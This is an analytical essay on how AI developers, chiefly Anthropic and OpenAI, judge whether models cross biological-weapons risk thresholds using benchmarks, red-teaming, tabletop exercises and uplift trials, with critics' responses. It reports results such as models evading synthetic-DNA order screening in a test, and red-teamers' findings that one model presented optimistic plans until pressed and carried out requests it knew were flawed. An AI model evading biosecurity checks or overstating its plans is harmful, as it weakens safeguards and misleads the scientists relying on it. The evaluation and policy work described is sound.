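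A novice may not get the full benefit of what the model knows. For its weapons knowledge questions, Anthropic treated the model as "proxying for" an uplifted novice, taking the model's score as what a novice with the model would achieve. This is accurate if the novice asks each question as well as the test does and then follows the answer, but novices may fall short on both. Sonnet 5 scored 45% on VCT, twice the expert average, but it still failed to give a fully correct answer to more than half of the questions. A novice who can't tell which answers are wrong may follow one of them for weeks.

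Seven experts made much the same point after OpenAI gave each of them three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent without refusals. They thought it could help users substantially, particularly graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields with laboratory experience and judgement. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and that the agent's errors of detail could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. These are opinions from short sessions, but they suggest that people with some training may gain most from an expert-level model. OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic relevant background, and these experts doubted how much the agent would help users at about that level.

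A model can also help a novice without beating experts. Someone who knows nothing about virology could learn a lot from a model that is right half as often as a virologist. The expert average is therefore a poor cutoff for ruling models out. In the invented example, if a model below that average may still have much of what a novice needs, the pass rate for models that cross the threshold would be well under 95%. Anthropic's two-part rule for the virology tasks in 2025 was better in this respect, because Anthropic treated a result as reassuring only if the model scored below 50%.

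### When every new model passes

Rule-out tests work only while some models fail them. In the invented example, suppose that models improve until 99% of those over the threshold pass, along with 98% of those under it. A pass then leaves the chance that a model is over the threshold at 20%, where it was before the test. A fail would still be informative, but fewer than 2% of models would fail.

VCT reached this point early. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average when Anthropic tested Opus 4, so Anthropic called the test saturated. A month later, Ho and Berg named VCT as the exception to saturation among the common public tests, but they were looking at the distance to a perfect score rather than at Anthropic's cut-off. Ruling models out depends on the cut-off. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks such scores, lists 2025 results from 40% for Claude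 Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. In 2026 Anthropic reported 45% for Sonnet 5, 47% for Opus 4.8, 50% for Opus 4.7 and 56% for Claude Mythos 5. VCT can still separate these models, but all of them are far above the expert average of 22.1%. On OpenAI's set of 350 virology questions, every model that OpenAI compared with ChatGPT agent beat the human average, including the much older GPT-4o.

Raising the cut-off wouldn't make the test useful again. If the cut-off on VCT were 60%, all of these models would fail, but that wouldn't show they lack knowledge a novice needs, since specialists average only 22.1%. Harder questions have the same drawback, because they require more obscure knowledge, which someone making a known weapon is less likely to need.

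Hard questions make more sense for thresholds about novel weapons, where the missing knowledge is rare, and Anthropic has moved its rule-out tests in that direction. When it updated Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it listed its rule-out tests under ASL-4, the next level up, and described the ASL-3 tests only as additional. A finding of "cannot rule out" then tends to become permanent for the lower threshold. Anthropic had left open returning Opus 4 to the weaker standard if the model turned out to be below the threshold, but a test that every new model passes could not provide that evidence.

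## The case for overall judgement when tests are saturated

When every new model passes a test, the developer has to decide about safeguards on other grounds. In 2026, Anthropic's specialists made an overall judgement based on test scores, red-teaming, exercises with human teams and their own experience of using the model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team says that understanding AI's contribution to biological risk takes more than quizzing a model. It wants tests that involve real people and closely resemble the threat.

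The invented example shows how such a judgement might work. Before testing, the developer put the chance that its model was over the threshold at 20%, and a saturated test left it there. Suppose experts then spend some days with the model and report that it rarely produces new ideas, and that such a report is four times as likely for a model under the threshold as for one over it. The odds that the model is over the threshold fall from 1:4 to 1:16, or about 6%. If an exercise with human teams then gives a result that is twice as likely for a model over the threshold as for one under it, the odds rise to 1:8, or about 11%.

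Nobody knows these ratios. Measuring them would require expert reports on models known to be on each side of the threshold, and Anthropic had not placed any model above CB-2 when it made its decisions in the summer of 2026. The ratios are therefore guesses, usually unstated, so two careful assessors can read the same reports and reach different conclusions.

### From pass marks to risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic still used a formal process to determine the AI Safety Level of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. That month it also adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on thresholds that tests rule in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic evaluated under this version.

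Under the new policy, Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports covering all its models, in which it considers their capabilities, the ways people might misuse them and the safeguards together. The February 2026 report includes an overall "risk-benefit determination" and a discussion of the benefits of Anthropic being a leading developer. In the system card for each major release, Anthropic explains how the new model changes the latest Risk Report.

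Saturation was one reason to rely less on pass marks, although Anthropic explains it most fully for AI research, not biology. Anthropic had used a set of AI research tasks as rule-out tests. It reported that by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 exceeded the marks for top human performance on all but two of the tasks, and that it no longer relied on them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic was "less confident" than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

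Anthropic also has less reason to settle whether a model crosses a threshold once the corresponding safeguards are in place. It applies the CB-1 safeguards to its recent models even though it finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether they cross that threshold. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic would have needed "compelling evidence to the contrary" to withhold them. The CB-2 safeguards, however, are not yet routine, so deciding that a model crosses CB-2 would have consequences.

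Outsiders can also learn more from an assessment that explains its reasoning than from a list of passes and fails. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was sceptical of these reports until he saw how much Anthropic disclosed without having to, some of it alarming. But readers need the underlying evidence to check the argument. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed what Anthropic wrote about AI research in its February report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. An assessment of biological risk that draws on a few experts' opinions could go wrong in the same way.

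### Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model so far in two forms. It gave a small number of vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, and released Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights and additional safeguards, to the public. To assess chemical and biological risks, Anthropic ran automated tests, red-teaming, a tabletop exercise and two small uplift trials.

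Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on VCT, far above the expert average. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on the two long-form virology tasks, where a score of 0.80 indicates notable capability. Mythos Preview, a weaker model, had scored 0.81 on the first task, so under a strict pass mark the stronger model would have failed a task that the weaker one had passed. Anthropic attributed the lower score to skipped steps, as it later did with Sonnet 5. This result is one reason to prefer overall judgement to fixed pass marks.

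Anthropic found another use for a saturated test relevant to CB-2, in which a model predicts which modified versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble correctly. Every Anthropic model since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had beaten the benchmark, so passing it revealed little. But Anthropic also gave the models training data that could mislead them. Earlier models did worse with some of these data than without them, while Mythos 5's results held steady. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

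The red-teamers praised the speed and breadth of the model's help. Two biology experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better, and several experts said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. They also found that it tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and that it presented optimistic plans and retracted them only when pressed. It made occasional errors that would have been catastrophic if nobody had caught them. An outside panel found that it often identified a scientific flaw in a request and then carried out the request anyway.

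In the chemistry tests, the model was more useful to people with more expertise. If that holds generally, experts' ratings of its help will overstate what a novice would get from it. CB-2 concerns a team with scientific training, so the same ratings are a better guide there. However, the experts were judging their own experience and had no comparison with similar people working without the model.

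### The tabletop exercise

Anthropic considered a tabletop exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed CB-2. The exercise used a beneficial task, planning how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates each worked for 16 hours with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, two of them world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans. Two of the three generalist pairs scored higher than all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic inferred that access to the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge.

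Both the specialist and generalist teams had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift. Suppose the generalists' plans earned 80 marks out of 100. Without the model, they might have earned 40, which would mean a large gain, or 75 if the task mostly rewarded good planning. The results are equally consistent with both. The exercise also can't show that the model closed a gap between specialists and generalists, because nobody measured their gap on this task without the model. A gap seems likely given who the specialists were, but the exercise didn't establish one.

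No teams did the work without the model, so the only comparison is the graders' estimate that it would have taken between 40 and 95 working days, with an average of 72.5. The teams with the model took 16 hours, or two working days. The model made the work about 36 times as fast if the graders meant working days for a whole team, or about 18 times if they meant working days for one person. Either speedup would be remarkable, but both depend on the graders' guess.

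With only six teams, the ranking could also be luck. If generalists and specialists were equally good with the model, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five (3/6 × 2/5), so the result is weak evidence that generalists do better.

The lack of teams without the model matters less for CB-2 itself. That threshold depends on whether a team with the model can manage without a world-leading specialist, so the relevant comparison is between generalists who have the model and specialists who don't. Anthropic compared the generalists with specialists who also had the model. Unless the model made the specialists worse, generalists who can match them in that comparison could presumably also match specialists working without it. The exercise is better evidence that the model can replace a specialist than that it provides uplift. But the teams only wrote plans to protect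 a crop, and nobody tested whether the plans would work.

### Why Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2

Anthropic considered two weaknesses the most disqualifying. Mythos 5 reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced approaches reviewers considered novel, and people needed their own expertise to separate its promising ideas from speculation. Its strategic judgement was also poor, because it accepted the user's framing of a problem and missed how errors build up over a long project. Both are reasonable grounds for the decision, since original ideas and a sense of what will fail are much of what a team would want from a world-leading specialist.

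More generally, Anthropic gave less weight to impressive scores and to experts' impressions from short sessions, because it believes that what AI can do in real settings tends to lag behind its performance on well-specified tests. It knows this effect best from software engineering, but believes the effect also applies to biology research.

Most people who have used these models for work would probably recognise the effect. But Anthropic gave no figure for it, so readers can't tell how high a score would have to be to outweigh it, and the same allowance could explain away almost any result. The allowance would be easier to accept if Anthropic said before testing how much it would discount the results and what evidence would lead it to stop discounting them. The lag in software engineering may also be a poor guide to the lag in biology. An engineer can usually run a program within minutes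 to see if it works, while a biologist may wait weeks for the result of an experiment, so the model's mistakes could waste more time and make the lag larger.

Anthropic's other general consideration was that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several attempts. This is a stronger reason to doubt that a novice would benefit than to doubt that a CB-2 team would. Such a team already has scientists and money, and it could hire someone skilled with language models, like the person in each pair in the tabletop exercise.

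Anthropic treats doubt differently at the two thresholds. When it can't tell whether a model crosses CB-1, it assumes that the model does. At CB-2, it counted doubts about how the model would perform in practice as reasons to conclude that the model had not crossed. But Anthropic allowed for being wrong, and described the decision as "much less clear" than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It therefore gave Fable 5 new filters that pass requests for advanced biological research to an older model. An overall assessment makes such intermediate responses easier than a simple pass or fail does.

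The conclusion also depended on Anthropic's revision of CB-2 the month before. The threshold had been whether a model could help expert-backed teams, and the revision changed it to whether a model could substitute for a world-leading specialist. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic called the change a clarification. Yet in June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams developing a novel weapon and materially increase their chances of success, which sounds very much like the help described in the earlier threshold. The argument that Mythos 5 was poor at original ideas would have counted for much less under that wording, because a model can help a team a great deal without having original ideas.

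### Claude Opus 5

Six weeks later, in July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after running only automated tests for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic said it had not held red-teaming sessions or uplift trials because Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5's capabilities. In Anthropic's published results, however, Opus 5 did at least as well as Mythos 5 on several of the tests.

| | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
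|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Long-form virology task 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Long-form virology task 2 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Evading checks on orders for synthetic DNA, by at least one method | 2 of 10 pathogens | 7 of 10 pathogens |
| Designing and predicting RNA sequences, first attempt | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | Modestly better than Mythos 5 |
| The same task with graded earlier attempts to learn from | Better on most measures | Slightly worse on most measures |
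| Predicting which virus shells assemble | Best model so far | As good or better in every condition |
| Red-teaming and exercises with people | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's conclusion on CB-2 | Not crossed, close to the threshold | Not crossed, less capable than Mythos 5 |

Anthropic judged Opus 5 the weaker model because, on longer and more open-ended work, it spent too long checking its own results and exaggerated the importance of minor changes. Anthropic's main example was a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan a protein-design project by itself. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one.

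Anthropic ran the experiment once with Mythos 5, which delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked, and twice with Opus 5, at two different effort settings. One Opus 5 run produced 17 unranked designs after the model gave up on ignoring the second protein. The other produced none, and the model was silent for the last eight hours.

Three runs are too few to show much about how often either model succeeds. If the models were equally good and exactly one run went well, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. The details of the failures are more informative than the count, because Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work in both of its runs, and Anthropic had noticed the same behaviour elsewhere. The RNA results where the models had earlier attempts to learn from also favour Mythos 5, but only slightly.

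The experiment may also have underestimated Opus 5 because it used an early version. For the automated tests, by contrast, Anthropic took the best score from several versions to estimate the most the model could do. More importantly, the model worked alone in the experiment. In a CB-2 team, somebody would probably notice that it had produced nothing for eight hours and tell it to stop checking and start designing. The experiment was therefore another model-only test, although longer and more realistic, and Anthropic still had to judge how much a team could get out of the model.

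### Inference by comparison with an earlier model

Anthropic argues that Opus 5 is below CB-2 because Mythos 5 is below CB-2 and Opus 5 is no more capable than Mythos 5 at the things CB-2 requires. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and arguing this way saves a lot of work. Anthropic released Mythos 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 within twelve weeks, and a full assessment of each would have required biologists, graders and red-teamers. It also makes sense for these specialists to spend their time on the models most likely to be dangerous.

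The second premise is more convincing when the new model is plainly weaker. Anthropic said that Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier, and Sonnet 5 scored well below Mythos 5 on VCT. But Opus 5's performance on the automated tests was similar or slightly better, which was arguably a reason to run the tests with people. Anthropic omitted those tests on the grounds that Opus 5 didn't extend its frontier, but they were among the best ways to find out whether that was true.

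The comparison also affected which safeguards Opus 5 received. Anthropic gave it the biological safeguards of the older Claude Opus 4.8, which lack the additional filters on advanced biology used for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. If Anthropic had shown only that Opus 5 was no more dangerous than Mythos 5, it would naturally have given Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5. Its decision requires the stronger claim that Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 in ways that matter. Most of the automated scores don't support that claim, so it depends largely on the protein-design runs and on Anthropic's general impressions of the model.

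Calling a model "less capable" also assumes that models can be ranked on a single scale. Opus 5 did very well on tasks with a clear goal and a checkable answer, while Mythos 5 was better at seeing open-ended projects through. A team with good strategists and little time for analysis might prefer Opus 5. A less capable model can also add more risk if more people can use it. Opus 5 was available to the general public with fewer biological restrictions than Fable 5.

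Errors can carry over from one assessment to the next. Suppose Anthropic is 90% sure that Mythos 5 is below CB-2 and 90% sure that Opus 5 is no more capable than Mythos 5. If the judgements are independent, the chance that both are correct is 81%. If Anthropic then compares a third model with Opus 5 and is again 90% sure that it is no more capable, the chance that all three judgements are correct falls to 73%. The third model could be below the threshold even if one of the judgements is wrong, so the chance that it is below may be higher than 73%, but the comparisons alone don't justify a higher figure.

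A mistake about the first model is especially serious because it affects every later assessment that depends on it. If Mythos 5 was in fact above CB-2, finding that five later models are no better would not reveal the mistake. Improvements too small for the tests to detect can also add up from one model to the next, so a series of "comparable" findings can end with a model much better than the first. Both problems are smaller if developers compare each new model directly with one they have assessed fully, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, and repeat the full assessment from time to time.

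### The return of tests with people

In September 2026 Anthropic brought back red-teaming and the tabletop exercise for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as the public Claude Fable 5.1. It now described its automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for assessing the chemical and biological risks of this class of model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, for much the same reasons as with Mythos 5, and kept the additional biological safeguards.

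Anthropic had meanwhile updated its version of VCT to work with newer models' settings for reasoning and effort, and the update reversed the order of the two earlier models. Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful, which is reasonable because a score of about 57% has a standard error of almost three percentage points if a model answers each of VCT's 322 questions once. Opus 5's small lead over Mythos 5 in July and its small deficit in September are therefore both poor evidence of which model knew more virology.

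Anthropic also plans to retire the test of evading checks on DNA orders, on which Opus 5 had done much better than Mythos 5. The test's automatic marking could reject approaches that might work and accept some that would not produce a functioning virus. Anthropic doubts that success on this test is strong evidence that a design would work, so the gap between seven pathogens and two may mean very little.

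The tabletop exercise used the same rice problem with five teams, two with specialists and three with generalists. This time the specialists scored marginally higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model largely makes up for generalists' lack of expertise in this scenario but leaves specialists a modest edge. This conclusion is more cautious than the one in June, and it fits the two exercises better than the claim that the model removes the difference altogether. All the teams again had the model. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, which at least suggests a large gain, but they were guessing how they would have done.

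For the first time, Anthropic included some of its own STEM fellows among the red-teamers, alongside the experts in chemical and biological defence. The model contributed substantially to the fellows' designs, but their plans were only marginally feasible, and they needed their own knowledge to ask it useful questions. The experts rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0.

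No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, which is perhaps the clearest evidence for the company's position on CB-2. The chemists disagreed, which shows how much such a result can depend on who is on the panel. The biologists who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to Mythos 5 or worse, whereas the automated tests showed modest improvement. This may be partly because the red-teamers used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training, which Anthropic suspects had more pronounced weaknesses than the released version. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, but with somewhat less confidence.

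## The case against the inference, from critics on both sides

Critics of model-only tests mostly agree that a score cannot establish how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but they disagree about which mistake follows from relying on scores. Some think companies explain away strong results and so release dangerous models with too few safeguards. Others think strong results are poor evidence of danger, and that alarm about them leads companies and governments to restrict useful technology and neglect better defences.

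### Strong scores and reassuring conclusions

In 2024, the researcher Luca Righetti made a detailed version of the first complaint about OpenAI's model o1-preview. OpenAI had rated the model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as medium because it could help trained experts plan an attack. The next level, high, was for models that would enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat. OpenAI had promised not to release such a model until safeguards had reduced the risk. It placed o1-preview below that level, arguing that making a biological threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

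OpenAI was preparing a laboratory test but released the model before finishing the test, citing three multiple-choice tests instead. Righetti argued that these could support OpenAI's conclusion only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and the model clearly failed them.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57% | 81% | Experts with internet access, about 79% |
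| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% | No expert score published |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 39.4% | Experts 60%, guessing 20% |

On ProtocolQA, o1-preview did about as well as experts, a comparison that OpenAI left out. The second test had no expert score, so Righetti could not say whether the model had failed it. He noted that hard multiple-choice tests often contain faulty questions, and that only 43% of the virology questions in one popular benchmark were free of errors. If this test had similar flaws, an expert might score no higher than 69%.

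o1-preview was clearly worse than experts only on Cloning Scenarios, the test least like coaching a beginner. The test covers planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA, and experts use specialised software and may take an hour per question. Its designers wanted to know whether models could assist professional biologists, and Righetti thought a model could fail it and still be quite useful to a novice.

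OpenAI could reply that its real argument was the need for manual skill and that the tests were only supplementary, but then no score on those tests could have changed its conclusion. ChatGPT agent also had no more manual skill than o1-preview, yet OpenAI treated it as High ten months later.

Righetti said he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and that he wasn't sure OpenAI could either. He gave OpenAI credit for publishing enough to let him check, and he did not claim that the model was dangerous.

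The designer of BioLP-bench, another test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, responded with a further worry. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and GPT-4o scored 53%, but on BioLP-bench they scored 7% and 17%. If both tests measure troubleshooting, it is odd that GPT-4o did only slightly better on one and more than twice as well on the other. The tests agree better when a model is compared with experts. On ProtocolQA, o1-preview scored 81% and experts scored 79%, while on BioLP-bench it scored 36% and experts scored an estimated 38%. However, the BioLP-bench experts were graduate students and the ProtocolQA experts had doctorates, so this agreement may be partly luck.

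Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, made the broader complaint in 2025 that OpenAI did not explain why its test results put its model o3 just below the threshold instead of above it, or which results would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It reported four tests of o3, which scored close to the maximum on one and matched or clearly beat experts on the other three.

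Stein-Perlman had similar objections to the other developers. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said its LAB-Bench tests were too easy to rule anything out. It then reported that its Claude 4 models scored below the threshold on the same tests, without mentioning its earlier view. Stein-Perlman also thought that developers often failed to get their models to perform as well as they could. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

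The phrase "on the cusp" proved imprecise. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that OpenAI used it again for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months after o3. By then OpenAI was already treating its leading models as High, so the wording had less practical effect. Stein-Perlman had doubted that test results would change companies' behavior. OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent is some evidence against him, although OpenAI never named a decisive score.

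### A narrow margin below a higher threshold

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a harder case, because it involved a trial with people. Anthropic's upper threshold at the time covered help for moderately resourced state programmes. Greenblatt thought Anthropic had ruled out this level of help from Claude Opus 4.5 based mostly on a text-based uplift trial, in which the model came extremely close to the cutoff. He was unsure how much confidence such a trial deserved.

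When a trial measures uplift narrowly below the threshold, the true uplift may still be above it. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 2 and the trial measures 1.8, with a standard error of 0.3. If nothing else is known about the model, there is about a one-in-four chance that the true uplift is 2 or more. That might be acceptable evidence for adding safeguards, but it is weak evidence for leaving them out. The one-in-four figure accounts only for the error from having few participants. A larger trial of the same kind would not reduce the separate uncertainty about whether a written plan is a good stand-in for the work of a state programme.

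Anthropic also reported red-teaming by experts, including some with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Greenblatt agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and thought Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold. But his reasons came largely from outside the report, such as the model's similarity to its predecessors and METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. He would have been much less sure from the report alone. He suggested that a company could reasonably admit that it can't evaluate its models well and is making its best guess.

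The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reached a similar verdict on the next model. He thought Anthropic was right to release it under the existing safeguards but that its process was "breaking down". MCNAIR took up the question again in September 2026, in its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. It pointed out how much Anthropic now depends on labour-intensive tests with people, and knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May. Tests with people address some of the objections to question sets, but outsiders would find them much harder to repeat.

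### Checking the reports against a standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned complaints of this kind into a checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what developers should publish about their chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist includes the number of questions, how answers are marked, the prompts and tools, human experts' scores, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

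Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped to write the standard, then applied it to three reports from the spring of 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For most tests, two of them independently compared the developer's account with every criterion that applied. An account "partially satisfied" a criterion if it included all the minimum details listed, and "satisfied" it if it also included most or all of the additional details listed for full credit. They settled their differences by discussion or, in a few cases, by majority vote, and gave the companies a chance to object. Their totals include both partially and fully satisfied criteria.

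| Model and test | Criteria at least partly satisfied | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3, ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3, long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Stein-Perlman had complained about the last omission. Without those conditions, a reader can't tell whether a conclusion depended on the test results.

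Missing details can change how a result looks. OpenAI gave o3 an easier version of VCT, with one correct option per question, and o3 tied with the older model o1 at 59%. When SecureBio used the format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in virology, though there had been a good deal. OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards.

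Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of VCT.

The audit measures what developers disclose, not how good their tests are. A developer could get a perfect score for a test that has nothing to do with novices. The standard also leaves out red-teaming and uplift trials, so Anthropic got no credit for reporting either. The sample was small, with three reports from one spring, chosen because they were among the most detailed available.

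Some reporting has improved since then. From OpenAI's 80% mark for GPT-Rosalind-6, for instance, readers can tell which result on that test would have supported the opposite conclusion. But *Evaluation Cards*, which covers AI tests of every kind, still found systematic gaps in reporting across 5,816 models.

Developers have a serious reason to withhold details. A question that names a pathogen and describes where people get stuck could help an attacker, and public questions can end up in a model's training data. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, makes a compatible recommendation in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which asks for one example question from each benchmark,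 with the hazardous parts removed.

Ho and Berg accept that this reason is partly valid but doubt that it fully explains the omissions, because reports also leave out details that seem unlikely to help an attacker, such as the range of a marking scale. A sentence saying what score would have changed the developer's mind would surely be no more help to an attacker. Government secrecy is a harder problem. According to Transformer, Anthropic says restrictions on access to information limit its understanding of who the attackers are and which capabilities matter to them. More openness from Anthropic would not fix that, though a review by people with security clearances might.

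### Why a high score may show little danger

Righetti thought the tests did not support OpenAI's sentence about hands-on laboratory skills, but other critics found it reassuring. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) quoted it in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, where they reviewed the public evidence on whether language models make it easier to gather information and plan an attack, and whether specialised AI tools trained on biological data help to design harmful agents. They concluded that neither posed an immediate risk.

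They found four studies of the first danger. Only one suggested that models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. In that study, a few groups of students used chatbots, and nobody compared them with students who had only the internet. RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, made that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant gain. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not say whether it was statistically significant.

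Peppin and colleagues' more lasting argument is that an attacker who has the information must still turn an idea into a living agent, grow and test it, and release it successfully. These stages require training, materials and a well-equipped laboratory, and they knew of no study linking better information from a language model to success at any of them. They therefore want developers to analyse the whole process instead of only measuring the information models can provide. They also argue that specialised tools require considerable expertise to use and that data about harmful agents are scarce. They would rather scrutinise models built for biology than every general-purpose chatbot.

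They also cite estimates, partly from Righetti, that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Sceptics can find this reassuring because almost everybody lacks what an attack requires. Someone more worried could reply that, if the number is that small, a model that supplied even some of the missing skill might multiply it.

The review's evidence on information is out of date. The studies used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and in April 2026 SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 exceeded every expert score on its question sets. Even in 2024, "no significant gain" was weaker evidence than it sounds. If a model raised the share of people who produce a good plan from 20% to 35%, a trial with 50 people in each group would detect the difference only about four times in ten. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were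 small, and they call it "irresponsible" to dismiss the risk. Several of them worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell language models, but the argument about the later stages doesn't depend on who makes it.

Critics also argue that attackers don't need AI to get information. CSET's *AI and Biorisk*, a 2023 explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the foundational information is already accessible and that even non-experts could cause biological harm without AI. A US commission on biotechnology likewise said in January 2024 that language models added nothing to what was on the internet. If so, the novice in the earlier invented example gains half a percentage point from the model instead of three.

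The usual reply is that information can be public and still be hard to find and use. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesised answer to a question and searching for the pieces, probably without success. Anthropic accepts the internet as the right comparison and has run planning trials on that basis. But VCT's designers chose questions whose answers are not online, so the claim that everything is already available explains o3's 44% on that test less well than it explains the high scores on textbook questions.

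The argument from available information is also hard to reconcile with the argument from later stages. If non-experts can already do serious harm without AI, the physical obstacles can't be very high, but if those obstacles stop almost everyone, it hardly matters how easy the information is to find. A sceptic can hold both views by separating small attacks from catastrophic ones, but must then say which obstacle prevents the catastrophic ones. Most say it is practical skill.

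### Whether manual skill is the main obstacle

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on the history of weapons programmes to argue for the importance of practical skill. She argues that access to technology was not what held those programmes back, and that analysts have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would make biological weapons easy to develop.

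Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. The Russian institute that designed it sent a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, detailed protocols and samples. The factory's staff still took five years to produce the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work with them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions.

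Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that written instructions leave out much of what their authors know. Some of that knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise they have it. Some exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A novice with an AI model would have none of this knowledge and could not tell when the model's instructions contained a critical error. A person who did produce an agent would still have to process it, scale it up and disseminate it, stages that most assessments ignore.

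Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, makes a narrower argument about hands-on skill. Biologists learn by apprenticeship, through many small failures under supervision. A protocol may call for handling a liquid gently, but how gently depends on the material and the equipment, and a beginner can ruin a sample without knowing why. Contamination can destroy weeks of work. Olvera cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated billion dollars and its own doctors and microbiologists, which sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop and harmed nobody. If execution is the obstacle, she argues, tests of knowledge may measure the wrong thing. She expects automated laboratories to make execution easier in time.

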